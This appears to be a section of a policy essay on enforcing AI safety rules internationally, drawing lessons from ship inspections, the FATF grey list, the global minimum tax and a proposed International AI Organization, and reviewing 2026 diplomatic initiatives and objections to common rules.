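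EU countries have also agreed to collect some of each other's fines. Under a 2005 law, a French authority can send a certificate to Germany, which then collects the fine as if it were German. Germany normally keeps the money, which gives its officials a reason to collect it. A similar agreement between the UK and the United States would let Ofcom collect from 4chan, but American courts would still refuse to enforce any fine that violated the constitutional right to free speech. The agreement would also have to cover regulators' fines expressly, since the Hague Judgments Convention does not cover them.

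Eight countries and the EU have signed a new treaty to help authorities confiscate criminals' assets, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty could help prosecutors pursue the cryptocurrency of a nudify service that breaks criminal law, but it is much less likely to help a regulator that accuses a company of skipping a safety test.

These agreements work between states that want to cooperate, but a country that makes money by hosting companies other countries object to has little reason to sign.

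### Nussbaum's prediction

In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicted that AI would move between countries much as dirty money does. He imagines a company that wants to use an AI model without safeguards to swing a neighbouring country's election, although its home country forbids this. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from an Irish firm, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law and leases a data centre in Brazil. The profits go to Guernsey. An investigator would need help from the authorities in all of these places, who might each find nothing illegal in their part of the business.

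Nussbaum expects governments to make large technology companies check their customers, as banks do, and to form international task forces. He doubts this will work much better than the fight against money laundering has. In 2023 he acknowledged that the best models belonged to big companies with a lot to lose, but thought models would get smaller and spread to others.

He was partly right. ClothOff, with its company in the British Virgin Islands and its alleged operators in Minsk, looks a lot like his example, but the leading developers still have large businesses in the United States or China. His argument is an analogy without measurements, but shipping, banking and tax have long enough records to test parts of it.

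### Inspecting ships in port

A Greek shipowner can register a ship in Panama or Liberia without sending it there. People call these registrations flags of convenience because some owners choose them to avoid stricter rules on safety, tax and working conditions. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping by tonnage.

In 1982, after a tanker accident spilled oil along the coast of Brittany, 14 European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in port. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum, now covers most of Europe's coast and Canada. Inspectors can board a ship whatever flag it flies and detain it until the owner fixes serious faults. They share the results, so a ship with a bad record in Rotterdam gets more attention in Genoa. Repeated detentions can lead to a ban from all the members' ports. The members also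 rank flags by how often they detain the ships flying them. A bad ranking brings more inspections, which gives owners a reason to avoid that flag and its government a reason to improve.

Inspectors detained ships in more than 9% of inspections in 2000 and less than 5% in 2005. The economists Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff studied Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001 and found that ships had 63% fewer faults at their second inspection than at their first. That is a large improvement, though some owners may have fixed only what they expected inspectors to look at.

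The system fails when a ship doesn't need the members' ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil under the flags of countries with lax oversight, or even under false flags. They load in Russia, which the other members have suspended from the Memorandum, and many unload in Asia, so European inspectors rarely get to board them.

Nussbaum argues that if owners of huge, easily tracked ships can escape regulation, owners of AI systems will find it even easier. He is too pessimistic about ships, since inspectors in Rotterdam can board one that flies a Panamanian flag. But he is right that AI is harder to inspect, because a chatbot reaches users over a network and passes through no port. The closest equivalent to a port inspection is a test that a government requires before a company may offer a model to the country's residents. A company can avoid the test by not serving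 those residents, just as the tankers avoid inspection by staying away from ports with inspectors.

### The money-laundering grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering. Experts from other countries examine each country's laws and whether its authorities achieve 11 specified outcomes, such as prosecuting launderers. If they find serious weaknesses, the FATF can put the country on its public "grey list" while the country carries out a plan to fix them, or on a separate blacklist in the worst cases.

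A bank in London may ask more questions about a payment from a grey-listed country, or decide that the business isn't worth the trouble, even though the FATF doesn't order banks to avoid these countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 IMF working paper that grey-listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP, which is $3.8 billion for a country with a $50 billion economy. Kida and Paetzold tried to allow for the other problems that often deter investors from listed countries, but their estimate may still be too high.

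Governments have changed their laws in response. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. But catching criminals is much harder than passing laws. The UN's crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of laundered money, and nothing since suggests that the share has become large.

The grey list is also easier to use against weak countries than powerful ones. The United States has never been on it, although Nussbaum points out that American states compete for this business too, with Delaware offering companies and South Dakota offering trusts.

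AI has some of the features that make the list effective. Cloud companies and chip suppliers could take the role of the banks, because they need to keep doing business in rich countries. But nobody can block a copy of model weights that is already on someone's hard drive the way a bank can refuse a payment. There is also much less agreement about how to recognise a safe model than a suspicious payment.

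### The global minimum tax

A government can lose tax revenue when a company reports its profits in a tax haven. In 2021, more than 135 countries agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15% for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a haven charges less, other countries may collect the difference.

Suppose a German group reports €100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some exemptions, the haven collects €5 million and Germany may collect another €10 million. If the parent company's country doesn't collect the extra tax, other countries where the group operates can. The company pays €15 million either way, so the haven's low rate saves it nothing, and the haven has a reason to charge 15% and keep the extra money itself.

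Bermuda had no corporate income tax before the global minimum tax agreement. In January 2025 it began taxing large multinationals' profits at 15%, without other countries having to threaten its trade.

However, the agreement has a large exception for American groups. In January 2026, after the United States threatened retaliatory taxes, the participating countries agreed to exempt these groups from the rules that let other countries tax their profits in havens. Bermuda can still tax an American company's subsidiary there, but if it stopped, Germany could no longer collect the difference.

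Governments could use the same idea for safety tests. If a provider's host country didn't require a test, each country where the provider had customers could run one and charge the provider for it. The provider would save nothing by choosing a lax host, and the host could earn the fees by testing the model properly. This would be harder than collecting missing tax, which officials can calculate from a company's accounts, because a safety test requires access to the model and the countries would have to agree on what counts as passing.

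### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, combine several of these methods. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole countries, not individual companies or models. It would work as follows:

1. States agree on minimum standards for AI that could threaten public safety.
2. Each state passes laws that meet the standards. It might license AI companies, models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
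3. The organisation checks both the laws and the state's ability to enforce them, then grants or refuses a certificate.
4. Certified states ban imports of products if an uncertified state's AI went into making them.
5. They also refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

The fourth and fifth steps could be conditions of certification. Each member of an agreement usually hopes that another will take on the burden of punishing a cheat. Under these conditions, a member that kept trading with an uncertified state would lose its own certificate, so members would punish cheats by default.

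A thousand H100s would take about a month to do 10²⁴ operations at 40% of their peak speed, so the suggested limits would cover many companies besides the leaders. Trager and colleagues offer these limits as examples and expect the threshold for models to change as methods improve.

Certifying states rather than companies has two advantages. A national regulator can act faster than an international body, and it can examine a company's secrets without showing them to inspectors from rival countries. A small state without enough experts could ask the international body to monitor companies on its behalf.

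Civil aviation already works partly like this. A UN agency audits countries' safety oversight and publishes the results. If American officials decide that a country falls short of the agency's standards, they can stop its airlines from flying to the United States. An airline therefore has a reason to want strict regulation at home.

An import ban has the advantage of binding a local buyer. If a bank in Frankfurt used a chatbot from an uncertified country, Germany could fine the bank without asking a foreign court for help. The ban would be harder to enforce on goods made with AI, because a customs officer can't look at a car and tell which AI model helped design it. The members would have to rely on importers' declarations and occasional audits, at least for ordinary goods.

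The ban could also break trade law if members applied it unfairly. The United States banned shrimp from countries it hadn't certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the ban's aim but ruled against how the United States had applied it, partly because it had given some countries more help and time than others. They upheld a more flexible version in 2001. A ban that allowed for different laws with the same safety results would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that required every country to copy EU law.

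The strictest form of agreement, which requires members to enforce trade bans, is the most fragile. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow until members dropped this requirement or the agreement collapsed. A government might accept losing trade with a small host country but not with the United States.

### A state that profits from hosting

Suppose a small country earns $600 million a year from data centres, mostly because it doesn't ask AI companies what they are doing. If it accepted certification, the companies that came for this reason would leave, cutting its earnings to $180 million a year, and it would spend $10 million a year on regulation. If it refused, the members' import bans would cost it $200 million a year.

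With only the import bans, it would refuse, because it would earn $400 million a year by refusing and $170 million by accepting. If the members also stopped its supply of chips, its hosting income would fall by $120 million a year and reach zero in the sixth year, because a fifth of the original chips would wear out or become obsolete each year.

| Total income | First 3 years | First 5 years | First 10 years |
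|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts certification | $510 million | $850 million | $1.7 billion |
| Refuses, but can still get chips | $1.2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Refuses and can't get chips | $840 million | $800 million | −$200 million |

Under the chip ban, refusing to join is a bad choice over ten years, but not over three. The country would do best to refuse for two years and then join, if it could still attract respectable customers. Even two years is a long time in AI, but the members could discourage the delay by making latecomers wait for new chips. If the country could buy enough chips from smugglers or a rival supplier, it would be back in the situation in the second row and would stay out.

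The members could also pay the holdout country to join. With only the import bans in place, it earns $230 million a year more by staying out than by joining, so a slightly larger annual payment would change its decision. That would cost about 50 cents a year per EU resident. But other countries might then open loosely regulated data centres in the hope of being paid to close them, so it would be wiser to offer help to every country that joins than to pay only those that hold out.

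The scheme could put strong pressure on a small host country but would put very little on the United States, whose government has the most power over AI companies. If the United States refused certification, the members would have to stop using most of the best AI models, and they couldn't cut off the chip supply because American companies design the chips.

### The position in late 2026

The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* calls the Council's 2024 convention the first internationally binding legal text on AI. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, and some of its treaties are open to countries outside Europe. A country that signs the convention isn't bound until it ratifies, and the convention takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. The United States signed it under President Biden.

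A country that ratifies the convention must apply it to its own public authorities, but can either apply it to private companies or deal with their risks in some other way. The convention creates no body that could fine a provider or order other countries to stop trading with the country that hosts it. It may improve national laws, but it does little for a country that already has a good law and can't enforce it abroad.

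Finland and Norway started a more ambitious effort on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release, and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider setting up a global body that would write standards, help check compliance and call governments together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

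The first signatories were leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which matters because both host data centres. The United States, China, the UK and France were not among the first signatories.

The proposed institution resembles the first three steps of Trager and colleagues' plan, without the trade bans. A body that can only convene states has no means of dealing with a country that declines to attend. The call's proposals on testing also go beyond existing law in all the middle powers that Schwab and colleagues mapped, except the EU.

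At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested they begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

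The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies must be accountable too, comparing them with the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). But the secretary-general can't make countries negotiate, and any permanent member of the Council, including the United States and China, can veto its decisions.

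The Barbados summit also proposed regional pools of AI chips, so that poorer countries could get a basic amount of computing power. Limiting access to countries that meet common safety standards could reward them for joining an agreement, though the summit didn't propose that condition. Governments, companies or foundations would need to pay for the pools.

Smaller agreements are easier to reach. On 12 November, Norway and the UK signed a letter of intent to explore joint work on model testing and international oversight. Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026) notes that the letter is not binding, but that the two governments plan a more specific memorandum. The Paris Call, agreed on 9 November, isn't enforceable either.

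The US government opposes international regulation of AI because it thinks regulation would harm innovation. President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", while the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has promised to keep seeking an agreement, according to POLITICO reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Trump prefers to deal with the companies directly. In September he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

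The governments that support common rules could start without the United States. Trager and colleagues suggest that like-minded countries could form a club first, because they would agree faster and trust each other with more information, though outsiders might see its standards as less legitimate. A club of the September signatories would form a large market, and its members could share test results and refuse the same unsafe services. But none of them is home to a leading American or Chinese developer, so they would still be regulating foreign companies.

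### The case against common rules

An international agreement can take decisions away from voters. The FATF has about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards, so most of them follow rules they had little part in writing. If AI certification worked the same way, a newly elected government might be unable to loosen its rules without losing access to chips. Tying certification to trade is meant to deter such changes, but the limit it puts on voters' choices is a real drawback. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

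Voters in most countries now have little control over AI services hosted abroad. Italians can elect a parliament that requires safety tests, but a company in Singapore can ignore the requirement. Giving up some freedom to write national rules may be worthwhile if the common rules are enforceable. This makes much more sense for a requirement to test whether a model can help make biological weapons than for a rule about what a chatbot may say, because countries disagree far more about speech.

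Mutual enforcement also helps repressive governments. The UN cybercrime convention, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, lets countries ask each other for electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups objected that some governments punish critics with sentences that long. The convention lets countries refuse some requests, but a small country may not want to refuse a powerful neighbour. An AI agreement would be safer if it covered only a short list of offences.

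A common rule can also repeat the same mistake in every country that adopts it. If only one country requires a useless test, its neighbours can learn from the mistake. Trager and colleagues' proposal would reduce this problem by setting only minimum standards and letting countries meet them in different ways, but even a minimum standard becomes hard to change when dozens of governments have to agree.

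Cheating may be the most serious difficulty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Violations of an AI agreement would be easier to detect, since large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, but they would become harder to detect as training gets more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a run that takes 20,000 chips today would take 625 in five years, which is below the threshold at which Trager and colleagues suggest licensing data centres.

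Honest countries could then end up in the worst position in the two-company game, holding back while a rival races. Inspectors would reduce that risk, but they might learn how a leading company trains its models and tell their own government. Letting each state inspect its own companies protects these secrets, but other states have to trust a regulator that may want its own country's companies to win.

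The plan also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues leave out systems built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence, because they think military limits would take much longer to negotiate. A government that wanted to cheat could therefore move a company's training run into a defence programme and keep the inspectors out. Ending that exemption would require governments to let foreign inspectors check military data centres, which is not part of the Finnish and Norwegian call.
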